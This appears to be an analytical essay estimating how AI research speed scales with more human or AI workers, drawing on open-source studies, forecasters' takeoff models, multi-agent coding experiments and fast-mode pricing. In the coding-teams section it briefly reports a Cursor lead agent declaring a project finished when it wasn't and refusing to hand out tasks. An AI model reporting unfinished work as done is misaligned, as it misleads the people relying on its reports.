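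These corrections explain about half of the disagreement. The share of projects with rising returns originally differed by 99 percentage points between the two studies. It still differed by 49 points after Gut and Goldman corrected both methods and applied each to all the projects. The studies also counted team members over periods of different lengths, five days in one and 295 days in the other. Gut and Goldman did not test the effect of this difference, which seems a likely source of much of the remaining disagreement.

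The dispute matters less for large companies than for small projects. Sornette's group itself found that the exponent declined in larger teams and stayed around 1 or less once more than 30 to 50 developers were active. Neither study suggests that a company with 1,000 coders would more than double its output by hiring another 1,000.

### A broader sample

Gote, Mavrodiev, Scholtes and colleagues tried to settle the question with a better sample in *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022). GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, is full of personal, abandoned and copied projects. Even among the roughly 160,000 active projects that met the team's first criteria, 59% had only two to four members. The team therefore drew equal numbers of projects from ten size bands, up to 1,711 members, and kept the 201 that passed a closer check. Together, these had more than 100,000 developers and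 3 million commits.

The study measured output over 42-week periods in eight ways, from the number of commits to the complexity of the code. On every measure, output per member fell as the team grew, in proportion to team size raised to a power between −0.20 and −0.34. That gives a λ of 0.66 to 0.80, so doubling a team would multiply its output by about 1.6 to 1.7.

The researchers then adjusted for how people worked together, using the number of colleagues whose code each developer had edited and the share of edits made to someone else's code. After this adjustment, doubling the team lowered output per member by 22% to 30%, which corresponds to a λ of 0.48 to 0.64.

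A forecaster has to choose between these two ranges, and the unadjusted one seems closer to the question. In larger teams, developers edit the code of more colleagues (up to a team size of about 50, after which the number levels off), and developers who do so also produce more. The adjusted range estimates the effect of growing the team while that number stays the same, but it doesn't stay the same when a company doubles its staff. The association between editing more colleagues' code and producing more is also probably partly arithmetic, since anyone who writes a lot of code will edit a lot of other people's.

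Gote and colleagues think the same pattern could explain why other researchers found rising returns. Suppose output per head falls with size both among teams whose members work closely together and among teams whose members rarely touch each other's code, but the close-working teams are more productive at any given size. If most small teams work separately and most medium-sized teams work closely, pooling the two kinds can make output per head appear to rise with size, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

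Estimates of λ are subject to biases in both directions. Successful projects attract contributors, so a large team may be productive for reasons that also made it large, which would push the estimate up. Many contributors do very little, especially in large projects, which would push it down. For research, the most serious problem is that code output is a poor measure of progress. If two teams unknowingly write the same program, the recorded output doubles. Repository studies therefore capture the time people lose to communication and waiting but miss much of the duplicated work, so λ for research should be somewhat lower than λ for lines of code.

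None of these figures is reliable to two decimal places. *Oops!... I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) repeated three influential studies of software projects, each with four different programs for extracting data from the projects' records. Two of the three overall conclusions held up with every program, but the underlying measurements often differed substantially because the programs' designers had made different small decisions, such as how to tell which names belong to the same developer.

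Evidence from companies is thinner. Gut and Goldman summarise a study by Lavazza and colleagues of a large set of industry projects, with output measured by what the software does for its users. The researchers discarded more than half of the data as unreliable. In most categories of the remaining data, they found no statistically significant evidence of rising or falling returns, though projects in Java and Visual Basic showed rising returns and projects in PL/I showed falling ones. Gut and Goldman also describe a literature review of 121 publications that found a slight negative effect of team size on productivity, and another of 99 publications that found a moderate one.

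Another study in their summary, by Murić and colleagues, suggests that the division of work matters as well as the headcount. It covered GitHub projects with fewer than 20 contributors and found rising returns, which began to weaken once a team had more than ten members. The researchers also calculated an "effective" team size, 2^H, where H is the entropy of the members' shares of the work:

H = −Σ fᵢ log₂ fᵢ

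Here fᵢ is the share of the work that member i does. Ten people who share the work equally have an effective size of ten. If one of them does 91% of it and the other nine do 1% each, the effective size is about 1.6. Productivity was higher in teams with a smaller effective size, which fits Brooks's idea of a surgical team. Estimating λ from headcount can therefore be misleading, because headcount doesn't distinguish a company that hires 1,000 people to support its best 50 coders from one that hires 1,000 more coders and divides the work evenly.

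### The values forecasters use

The forecasters' values are judgements, partly informed by research of this kind. The last column of the table gives 2^(1/λ), the factor by which staff must grow to double serial labour.

| Value | Who uses it | Basis | Staff needed to double serial labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Greenblatt, in an estimate of software progress | Taken from Davidson's model of AI takeoff | 2.7 times |
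| 0.6 | Davidson and Houlden of Forethought | Crowding only, with a separate exponent for the limit set by compute | 3.2 times |
| 0.55 | Greenblatt | Median guess for changes near a company's present size | 3.5 times |
| About 0.5 | AI Futures Model | Estimates for human researchers | 4 times |
| 0.4 | Greenblatt | Harsh case, which he believed came from studies of software engineering | 5.7 times |
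| 0.1 to 0.3 | Kwa | Includes the limit set by compute | Not comparable (a true λ of 0.3 would need 10 times) |

Apart from Kwa's, these values differ less in their effects than they seem to. Doubling a company's staff multiplies serial labour by 1.32 at λ = 0.4 and by 1.62 at λ = 0.7. The open-source evidence supports similar values once it is marked down somewhat for the duplication it misses. For a company of several hundred to a few thousand coders, 0.5 to 0.7 is a sensible central range and 0.4 a reasonable low case. A company may be able to change its own λ, and Trammell suggests that forecasters estimate the returns to investing in technologies that make AI research easier to divide.

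The choice of value has a much larger effect on a direct conversion from staff to speed than on the forecast date of full automation, which also depends on many other things, including the growth of computing power. *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* lowers the value in Davidson's takeoff model from 0.7 to 0.1. This is a drastic change, since at 0.1 it takes 1,024 times the staff to double serial labour. It moved the date of full automation from 2040 to 2045 under the model's best-guess settings, and by only two years under its aggressive ones.

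### Counting the compute limit twice

Kwa's range of 0.1 to 0.3 looks like a far harsher view of teamwork than anyone else's. It comes from a discussion of the AI Futures Model, in which he described it as the power that turns the combined labour of humans and AI into "serial uplift". The equations of METR's simpler timelines model, which Kwa also wrote, make clear what the number includes. Leaving aside the growing difficulty of finding improvements, the model has

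research speed ∝ (parallel labour)^α × (compute)^ζ

Kwa assumes that α and ζ (zeta) add up to between 0.8 and 1, and that α makes up between 12% and 35% of the sum. So α is between 0.10 and 0.35, nearly the same range as in the discussion. α measures the effect of extra labour on research speed when compute stays the same, so it includes the limit set by compute and isn't a λ that measures crowding alone. Kwa describes the underlying ranges as educated guesses, drawn from other forecasting models and from asking around.

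The model has no separate term for crowding, so inferring Kwa's view of it requires a further assumption. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, puts λ at 0.6 and gives serial labour an exponent of 0.5 in the production of research, with compute supplying the rest. The two exponents multiply, so the combined exponent for the effect of extra staff on research speed is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the top of Kwa's range. If Kwa's figures included the same exponent of 0.5 for serial labour, his implied λ would be between 0.2 and 0.6. He may still be more pessimistic than Davidson and Houlden, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 0.6 and 0.1.

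If a company multiplies its number of coders by ten and keeps its compute fixed, Davidson and Houlden's values imply that its serial labour rises by a factor of 4.0 and its research speeds up by a factor of 2.0. A forecaster who mistakes their combined exponent of 0.3 for λ, and then applies the exponent of 0.5 for compute, gets a speedup of only 1.4. The opposite mistake is to treat the 4.0 increase in serial labour as the research speedup.

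Davidson and Houlden write their equation in two ways that are easy to confuse. In the main model, λ applies to labour and compute together. In a simpler calculation elsewhere in their report, it applies only to the number of researchers. In both versions, thirty times as many researchers speed up research by a factor of 2.8. If the same researchers instead work thirty times as fast, the main model still gives 2.8, but the simpler calculation gives 5.5. Only the simpler calculation matches the definition of serial labour, because it applies no crowding penalty to speed.

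This has confused even forecasters. In an online discussion, one proposed a median λ of 0.4, saying that very little evidence constrains the number and that some people see support for values as low as 0.2. Greenblatt replied that such figures were implausible, but later suspected that they had been discussing different constants and that the other forecaster's included the compute bottleneck. The other forecaster wasn't entirely sure.

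If the number would change when the company bought more chips but kept the same staff and organisation, it reflects more than λ.

### Stretching a marginal value

Greenblatt objected that a λ of 0.4 would make 1,000 researchers of average skill at a company such as OpenAI only as useful as one of them working sixteen times as fast, doing sixteen years' work in a calendar year. He found this implausible. He was much more comfortable with the claim that 1,000 researchers are as useful as 100 working 2.5 times as fast, although that follows from the same λ.

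A company's λ at the margin describes a modest change from its present size, when it already has many people to coordinate. An average over the whole range from 1,000 researchers down to one also covers the first few researchers, who get in each other's way much less because they can work on separate problems and know what the others are doing. Greenblatt therefore considered 0.4 quite plausible at the margin, but gave only about a 15% chance that the average over the whole range is below 0.4.

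For illustration, suppose λ is 0.9 as a team grows from 1 person to 10, 0.7 from 10 to 100, and 0.4 from 100 to 1,000. The three steps multiply serial labour by 7.9, 5.0 and 2.5, so the team of 1,000 is 100 times as useful as one person. The average λ over the whole range is 0.67. Someone who measured 0.4 at the company's present size and applied it to the whole range would estimate 16 times instead of 100.

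The error can just as easily go the other way. If λ keeps falling as teams grow, a value measured on 1,000 people will be too high for 1,000,000, and no human organisation has a coding team that large to measure.

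## Testing how well AI agents work in parallel

Forecasters take their values of λ from human teams, but most of the workers in their forecasts are copies of AI models. An AI agent is a model that carries out a long task in steps, using tools such as a code editor, and a company can run many copies at once. In 2026 several groups put teams of agents to work on programming and research. Few tried to measure λ, but some of their results can be converted into a value of it. Those values range from about zero to about one, depending largely on how easily the work can be divided among agents.

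### Why the penalty might be smaller or larger

Human teams lose much of their time passing knowledge between members. Copies of an agent can skip most of this, because they share the same training and can read each other's logs. Trammell therefore thinks switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time improvement in how well research runs in parallel, though he expects some limit to remain.

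Even when agents can communicate easily, reading each other's messages takes time. If each of 100 agents writes a page of notes an hour, an agent that follows all the others has 99 pages to read every hour.

Copies also tend to think alike. In the earlier example of 100 ideas, ten researchers choosing at random covered 9.6 on average, but ten copies that all preferred the same idea would cover only one. Trammell calls the present lack of variety among copies a severe limitation, but expects further training could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

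Agents can also be bad at delegating. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a lead agent at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. The agent sometimes refused to hand out more than a few narrow tasks, did the work itself, or declared the project finished when it wasn't. Lin attributes this to Cursor giving the agent too many roles at once.

### How to measure λ

Trammell proposes giving groups of agents of increasing size the same well-defined problem and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. His example is making NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train. Historical records make it hard to separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of finding ideas, but in this experiment every group starts from the same program, so larger groups don't begin with a harder problem.

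A larger team does get further in the period, however, and so reaches the harder improvements sooner. The way to remove that effect is to compare how long the teams take to reach the same point. If a team with n times as many agents gets there S times as fast, then

λ = log S / log n

Here is an invented example, in which the target is to cut a small model's training time by 20%.

| Agents | Hours to reach the target | Speed compared with one agent | λ since the previous row |
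|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 | – |
| 4 | 16 | 2.5 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 10 | 4 | 0.34 |

Sixteen agents make progress four times as fast as one, so λ over the whole range is log 4 / log 16, or 0.5. The 0.34 is more relevant to someone who plans to go from 16 agents to 64.

Comparing the amounts of progress directly would underestimate λ. Suppose that after ten hours the single agent has cut training time by 12% and the 16 agents have cut it by 20%. The ratio is 1.67, which would make λ only 0.18. But the extra eight percentage points are harder to find than the first 12, and they would be just as hard for one very fast agent. Anyone who runs the test for a fixed period should therefore leave the single agent running afterwards to see when it matches the 16 agents' result.

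The single agent also has to use its time well. In principle λ can't be above 1, because one agent at double speed can do whatever two agents at normal speed do, by switching between their jobs. Yet Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* that on one machine-learning task, a team of two agents working for six hours beat one agent working for twelve, with average scores of 57.4 and 52.7. The single agents had already reached 52.0 after six hours, so their second six hours added only 0.7 points. The better of two agents that never communicated scored about the same as the team, so the team's advantage came from the second agent's fresh attempt rather than from teamwork. The single agent could have made a fresh attempt itself by starting again at the halfway point.

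Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* that agents make smaller changes as their record of past attempts grows. On a programming-contest problem, they let a single agent that had stalled make 30 more proposals. Its score improved by 1.6% if it continued as before, and by 4.5% if it discarded everything except its best solution. A test of λ should let the single agent restart in this way, because almost any team will look good compared with a stalled agent.

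A shortage of computing power can also distort the test. *Athanor* (2026) describes a four-day run in which research agents spent 3.6% of their session time reasoning and 87% waiting for their jobs to finish. If more agents had shared the same chips, many would probably have waited longer, and the result would have reflected a shortage of chips as well as crowding. The simplest remedy is to give every team, including the single agent, more chips than it can use. If a chip is added with each agent instead, the test measures the combined effect of increasing labour and compute.

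Large teams can also get misleadingly high scores. *AutoScientists* (2026), which used teams of agents to improve the training of a small language model, notes that its agents checked their results against the same data throughout the search. A team that makes more attempts has more chances to find a change that happens to suit those data, so the final comparison should use data that no agent has been able to test against.

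### Coding teams

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks. In each task, the two agents had to add different features to separate copies of the same open-source program, and they could message each other. The researchers then merged the changes and ran the tests for both features. Pairs built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, leading models of late 2025, succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that wrote both features. In a smaller trial with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

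The agents used as much as a fifth of their steps to send messages. The messages reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly change the success rate, because agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still write code based on incompatible assumptions. In 42% of the 50 failures that the researchers read closely, an agent had clearly explained what it was doing and its partner had not taken this into account.

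These are success rates, but λ depends on speed. If a pair took half as long as the single agent and succeeded half as often, it would produce the same number of working results per hour, and λ would be zero. The benchmark is also a hard test of teamwork because its features overlap by design, and a sensible manager would often give both features to the same agent.

Cursor had similar trouble when it tried to build a web browser with agents. At first it ran agents of equal rank that claimed tasks through a shared file, which only one agent could change at a time. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for the file. Lin later gave the figure as one to three, which corresponds to a λ between 0 and 0.37. The agents also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe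 changes.

Cursor then divided the agents into planners, which split up the work, and workers, which each completed one task without talking to other workers. Hundreds could now work on the same code, and in an interview with Willison, a software developer, Cursor put the peak at about 2,000. But other bottlenecks appeared. Cursor had an "integrator" agent check every change, then removed it because hundreds of workers were queuing for it. The workers also overloaded the machine's disk by all compiling the whole browser at once. A later run, in which the agents split the browser into self-contained parts, worked several times as fast. Lin doesn't compare the improved system with a smaller team, so its λ is unknown.

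At Anthropic, 16 Claude agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that this took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. While the compiler was failing many separate tests, the work was easy to divide because each agent could pick a different test. Then the agents tried to compile Linux, which is one enormous task. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so having 16 agents instead of one didn't help.

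Carlini solved this with an existing compiler, GCC. In each trial, GCC compiled most of the Linux files and Claude's compiler handled a random selection of the rest. If the result failed, the fault was in the files Claude's compiler had handled, so different agents could look for different bugs. Nobody timed a single agent on the same project, but λ must have been close to zero before the change and well above it afterwards, with the same model and number of agents. Trammell also suggests measuring this effect by tracking how the point at which extra agents stop helping moves as people invest in better coordination tools.

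### Experiments that hold total work constant

Some studies that seem to show no benefit from extra agents address a different question. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), for example, compared single agents with small teams in 260 combinations of model, task and form of organisation. Teams and single agents had the same total computing budget, so each team member could take fewer steps than an agent working alone.

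The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, where different agents could study different kinds of evidence, the best form of team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning task based on the game Minecraft, the worst form scored 70% lower. A single agent crafts an object there by looking up the recipe and moving the materials. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, although only the crafting needed doing. On a set of real software bugs, teams scored between 2% and 15% lower than single agents.

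Extra agents could still be useful despite a 2% loss at equal total work, because a team whose members work at the same time may well finish sooner with a result that is nearly as good. The experiment measures the loss from dividing a fixed amount of labour, whereas λ describes what happens when a company adds labour.

The same problem affects a result from Tan and colleagues that looks very discouraging. They compared one agent with four working separately to improve the training of a small language model, and with the same total budget, both set-ups did equally well on average. If each agent spent money at the same rate, the four finished in about a quarter of the time, which gives a λ of about 1. That is probably too high, since the single agent may have stalled long before its money ran out. On the programming-contest problem, four agents did 21% better than one for the same money, which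 would put λ above 1 and suggests that stalling did affect the comparison.

### More agents on research tasks

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a robotics study, comes closest to a proper measurement. In it, coding agents developed control programs for real robots, with one robot per agent. The agents tested different ideas and copied successful ones from each other. When the task was to push a T-shaped block into place, going from one agent to eight cut the time to reach the target from roughly five hours to two. When the task was to insert pins into holes, the time fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes.

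The speed-ups are about 2.5 and 2.25, so λ is about 0.44 for the first task and 0.39 for the second. Those values are close to the low case for human teams, but they reflect adding robots as well as agents. Eight agents sharing one robot would surely have gained less. As the team grew, the agents spent more of their time summarising each other's work and less running experiments.

Wang and colleagues tried much larger teams. Each agent usually worked for 12 hours and could post notes on a shared forum. On all four tasks where they ran the largest teams, the average score was lower with 100 agents than with 64. When the researchers ran ten separate teams of ten and kept the best team's result, it beat that of one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. The likely reason is that agents copy each other. In one run, six of an agent's eight teammates resubmitted its new best solution within ten minutes. Copying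 spreads a good idea quickly but can leave a big team with only one approach. The evidence for the largest teams is thin because each task had at most two runs with 64 or 100 agents. The largest teams' forum also listed only the newest and unread posts, while smaller teams could see the whole list, so a better forum might have prevented some of the decline.

On three tasks, Wang and colleagues' teams did worse when one agent, the manager, assigned all the work than when they had no manager. They did worse even than agents that never communicated. The workers had to wait for the manager and could learn of each other's findings only through it. Planners seem to have helped Cursor, but on a different kind of task. A browser has hundreds of parts that somebody has to assign to different agents, whereas in each of Wang and colleagues' tasks the agents had to find a single best solution.

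Work that divides into separate searches should have a much higher λ. If 1,000 agents each search a different part of a large DNA database for new enzymes, they have little need to communicate, so in 20 hours they might get through nearly as much as one agent would in more than two years. Working out what a newly found enzyme does would be harder to divide.

Such projects also tend to grow with the number of agents. The software blog post *Amdahl, Gustafson, coding agents, and you* applies to coding agents the computer scientist John Gustafson's observation that people use bigger computers to solve bigger problems, which are easier to divide. Nine workers finish the earlier ten-hour job, which has one indivisible hour, five times as fast as one worker does. If the nine workers instead get nine times as much of the divisible work, they finish in ten hours what would take one worker 82, a speed-up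 of 8.2. A test that gives larger teams larger problems will therefore overstate how much faster they would finish a problem of fixed size.

This evidence doesn't justify a separate λ for AI. The few values based on timing or throughput are at or below the low end of the human range, but they come from small teams and early ways of organising them, and Cursor and Carlini both removed large losses within months or weeks. For AI coders on a shared project, a forecaster could keep 0.5 as the central value and use a wider range than for people, perhaps 0.3 to 0.8.

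### Misleading measures of progress

Counts of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, are easy to collect but are weak evidence about λ. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had between 1 and 32 agents build web applications, and found that tokens per agent were usually lowest with about eight agents. They note that this doesn't directly measure the quality of the work or how long it took. If eight agents each use half as many tokens as one agent would alone, the team uses four times as many, and the extra tokens could be useful code or conversation between agents. In the robot experiments, the total number of tokens needed for success rose much faster than the time fell.

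Lines of code are no better a measure, because duplicated work increases the count. Carlini found that Claude often rewrote functions the compiler already had, and assigned one agent to merge the duplicates. Cursor's agents wrote over a million lines for the browser, but an early version used a design that could never have grown into a full browser, and its lines would still have counted as progress.

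Best-of-many sampling is a subtler trap. Here many agents attempt the same problem separately, and an automatic scorer picks the best attempt. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best score is

μ + σ × a

where a depends only on the number of attempts and is about 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for a hundred. With a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the expected best score rises from 65 to 75 when the number of agents goes from ten to a hundred. With a standard deviation of 2, it rises only from 53 to 55. The agents don't cooperate in either case, so the larger gain comes entirely from their being less consistent. The method also needs a quick and reliable way to tell which attempt is best, which researchers often lack when the only real test of an idea is an expensive training run.

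## Counting longer hours and faster work

The conversion formula counts longer hours and faster work in full, with no crowding penalty. But people get tired, fast AI costs more for the same work, and coding faster doesn't shorten the time a coder spends waiting. The factor used in the formula should therefore often be smaller than the nominal increase in hours or speed.

### Longer hours for people

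The best-known evidence on long working weeks comes from British munitions factories in the First World War, where people worked 60 to 100 hours a week, according to Government Executive's *You Really Can Work Longer Hours Without Killing Your Productivity* (2014). In *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014), the economist John Pencavel compared the hours and output of munition workers, most of them women. Output was proportional to hours up to a threshold, which Soon's *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?* puts at 49 hours a week. Above the threshold, output still rose, but each extra hour added less. Government Executive's subheading, that anything over 49 hours doesn't really improve output, is a stronger claim than Pencavel's.

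On this evidence, the extra hours count in full when a working week goes from 40 hours to 48, so serial labour is multiplied by 1.2. Going from 40 to 80 less than doubles it. If every hour after the 49th is worth half an ordinary hour, a value chosen only for illustration, an 80-hour week is worth 64.5 ordinary hours and multiplies serial labour by 1.6. On the same assumption, a company whose staff already worked 60 hours would gain only 18% by going to 80, although its staff would work a third more hours.

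Long weeks may also reduce later output. Pencavel (2016), in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, examined whether people who don't have enough time to recover from one long week perform worse in the next. If so, output during a two-week sprint is a poor guide to what the same weekly hours would produce over a year.

Munitions work is very different from coding. Soon also describes a study by Collewet and Sauermann of a Dutch call centre, which is closer to office work. They found that agents handled calls slightly more slowly as their hours increased, with no threshold, but the longest week in their data was 43 hours, so the study can't show what happens beyond 49 hours. Neither study covers programmers, whose mistakes when tired may take up colleagues' time weeks later. It seems safest to count coders' hours in full up to about 50 a week and to discount the rest substantially.

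### Round-the-clock AI work

An AI coder can work all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times as many as a person on a 40-hour week. This factor should be counted as longer hours rather than more coders. If 1,000 AI coders at human speed replace 1,000 people and never stop, serial labour rises by a factor of 4.2, because each coder still has only 999 colleagues to coordinate with. Counting them as 4,200 full-time coders would give a factor of only 2.05 at λ = 0.5. This mistake is easy to make when the number of AI coders comes from dividing their total weekly output by one person's weekly output.

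Greenblatt and Lifland assume AI researchers that are 50 times as fast as people. That figure includes a factor of 3 for working around the clock, which implies a comparison with people who work 56 hours a week. The remaining factor is about 17, or about 12 if the comparison is with a 40-hour week. It includes thinking speed, the AIs' advantage in coordinating with each other, and their use of weaker models to get some tasks done faster.

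The 50 already includes work on nights and weekends, so a forecaster who multiplies it by 4.2 for longer hours counts that time twice. It also includes some of the benefit of better coordination, which is counted twice if the forecaster combines the 50 with a higher λ on the grounds that AIs coordinate better than people.

Round-the-clock work counts in full only if the AI doesn't need people outside their working hours. Suppose an agent needs a human decision after every two hours of work, and people are available from nine to five on weekdays. At best, someone answers its questions just before leaving, and it works until seven. It then works 50 hours a week, only 1.25 times as many as a person. An agent that could go 16 hours between decisions could work from Monday morning to Saturday morning without stopping. That is 120 hours, three times as many as a person.

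### What determines a model's speed

Companies usually give a model's speed in output tokens per second. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, and Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, measured 54 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At these rates, a model writes about 190,000 tokens an hour, far more than anyone can type. But its output includes reasoning that a person would do silently, some of which doesn't help finish the task, so its speed relative to a person has to be measured by finished work. A model that takes half an hour to do a task that takes a person ten hours is 20 times as fast. The token rate is more useful for comparing two speeds of the same model.

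To produce a token, chips must read the model's active parameters from memory. These are the learned numbers the model uses for that token. A larger model usually has more of them, so it runs more slowly on the same chips. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026), by the AI chip maker Cerebras, describes the resulting choice between speed and intelligence. Faster memory speeds up the model, and so does splitting it across more chips so that each reads only a part.

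The operator can also change the batch size, the number of copies that the chips serve at once. The chips read the parameters once for the whole batch, but they have to read each copy's own context (the text it is working on) separately. As a simplification,

time per token = (W + n × K) / B

where W is the amount of parameter data, n is the number of copies in the batch, K is the amount of context data per copy, and B is the amount of data the chips can read per second. Here is what the formula gives for an invented system with W = 100 gigabytes, K = 1 gigabyte and B = 20,000 gigabytes per second.

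| Copies in the batch | Tokens per second for each copy | Tokens per second in total | Relative cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50 | 15,000 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 167 | 3,333 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 198 | 198 | 76 |

Cutting the batch from 300 copies to 100 doubles each copy's speed and makes each token 50% more expensive. Serving a single copy nearly doubles the speed again, but makes each token 50 times as expensive as it was with 100 copies. Real systems also need time for arithmetic and for passing data between chips, but their cost per token rises steeply for the same reason.

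Running a model much faster takes different hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service on Cerebras chips that runs the model GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, 14 times its standard speed. This 14 isn't comparable with the 17 in Greenblatt and Lifland's estimate, because the 17 is relative to people.

### What faster thinking costs

In early 2026 Anthropic began selling a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that ran up to 2.5 times as fast for six times the price per token, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. Fast modes have since become much cheaper. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable generally available model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Its fast mode is also up to 2.5 times as fast, for twice the price. OpenAI's *Fast mode* offers the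 same speedup at the same price multiple for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Such prices give a rough exchange rate between speed and copies. A buyer who pays six times as much for 2.5 times the speed could apparently have had six slower copies instead. Six copies are as useful as one fast copy if 6^λ = 2.5, which makes λ about 0.51. But that is correct only if the fast copy costs six times as much per hour, and these prices are per token. The fast copy also gets through 2.5 times as many tokens in an hour, so it costs 15 times as much to run, and the buyer could have had 15 slower copies. If S is the speed ratio and P is the ratio of prices per token, the two options are equally useful when

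λ = log S / log(P × S)

If the true λ is higher than this, the slower copies are the better purchase. If it is lower, the fast copy is.

| Service | Speed ratio | Price ratio per token | Slower copies for the same money per hour | Break-even λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode at launch | 2.5 | 6 | 15 | 0.34 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | 2.5 | 2 | 5 | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | 6 | 6 | 36 | 0.50 |

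The last row combines the speed reported by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *最高每秒 300 个词元* (2026) with the prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

At λ = 0.5, a buyer in early 2026 should have chosen the slower copies, because 15 of them were as useful as one copy running 3.9 times as fast. At the end of the year, the fast copy of Fable 5.2 is slightly better, because five slower copies are only as useful as one running 2.2 times as fast. The speed ratio and the assumed λ didn't change, so a forecaster who wants to trade speed for copies over several years also has to forecast the price of a fast copy relative to slower ones.

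The calculation is only an illustration. Prices include profit and promotions, and OpenAI plans to raise the price of Ultrafast for GPT-6.2 Astra from three times the standard rate to six times in March 2027. A company that runs its own models pays for chips instead of paying these prices. The speeds are maximums, and Anthropic's *Fast mode* notes that the gain is in output speed, not in the wait for the first token. The calculation also leaves out the people needed to supervise five or 15 copies instead of one. The value of λ has to be the one for the buyer's current team size.

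Companies also sell slower work at a discount. OpenAI takes 30% off the standard token price of GPT-6.2 Astra for eligible background requests that can wait up to two hours, and 40% for those that can wait up to eight. Anthropic recommends standard speed for long tasks that an agent does on its own, and fast mode for work such as live debugging, where a person is waiting for each answer. A research company has the most reason to pay for faster work when its next experiment can't start until the agent has finished.

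Timing whole tasks is a better test than counting tokens. WorkOS, a software company, ran the same coding task on two of OpenAI's service tiers. The median time was 1,544 seconds on the standard tier and 1,052 on the more expensive priority tier, which was therefore 1.47 times as fast, though there were only four runs on each tier. The company also paid for the fast mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found that it only matched the standard speed of OpenAI's service for developers, so a speed ratio can't be interpreted without knowing the baseline.

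### Waiting for experiments

Faster thinking doesn't shorten an experiment's running time. Suppose an agent works overnight for 14 hours, spending four of them thinking and writing code and ten waiting for its programs to run. If it thought and wrote code 14 times faster, the four hours would shrink to 17 minutes, but the whole job would still take 10.3 hours and run overnight. If the agent had spent all 14 hours thinking, the job would take one hour, and the team could fit eight such jobs into a working day.

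OpenAI expects gains of the second kind, at least for some work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026), the company said that research teams who usually start experiments overnight and read the results in the morning could instead complete several rounds in a day. The work it described consists of searching for information, querying data and putting together the results, which takes little computing beyond running the model. Faster thinking saves less time in training experiments. Agents in the *Athanor* run spent 3.6% of their session time reasoning, so a 14-fold increase in thinking speed would have saved only about 3% of the time.

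While an experiment runs, an agent can use some of the wait to prepare the next one, study earlier results more carefully or start another experiment on other chips. But a very fast agent soon runs out of useful preparation, and running more experiments at once requires more chips.

A forecaster should count each of these delays only once. Short waits within coding, such as for a program to compile or a test to finish, slow the coder and should lower the speed factor. The running time of research experiments belongs in the later step that combines serial labour with experiment compute.

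### Human review and decisions

Working faster doesn't avoid the ceiling in Amdahl's law if AI does the divisible part of a job and people do the rest at their usual pace. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, builds a mathematical model of this situation. It treats a task as a series of E small decisions. A share ν (nu) of them are "novel", meaning that the agent can't reliably guess what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. People also check the agent's output, correct its errors and divide the task into suitable pieces. In total,

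human effort = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where the three constants are the average effort per decision of checking, correcting and dividing. A better agent can lower the constants, but a task twice as large still takes twice the human effort.

Liang gives an example in which 30% of decisions are novel (ν = 0.3). Specifying a novel decision takes one unit of human effort, checking takes 0.05 units per decision and correcting an error takes two. The agent gets 95% of routine decisions right but only 30% of novel ones, so it makes about 0.245 errors per decision. The average human effort per decision is then 0.3 units for specification, 0.05 for checking and 0.49 for correction, or 0.84 in total. With a far better agent, which makes fewer errors and catches 80% of those it does make, the total falls to 0.36, most of which is specification.

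For a rough estimate that leaves out checking and errors, suppose that 30% of a job is judgement that people still do at their old pace. If AI does the other 70% at 2.5 times human speed, the whole job goes 1.7 times as fast. At 14 times human speed, the job goes 2.9 times as fast, and no agent could make it go more than 3.3 times as fast. If people's share were 10%, the same two AI speeds would make the job go 2.2 and 6.1 times as fast, with a limit of 10.

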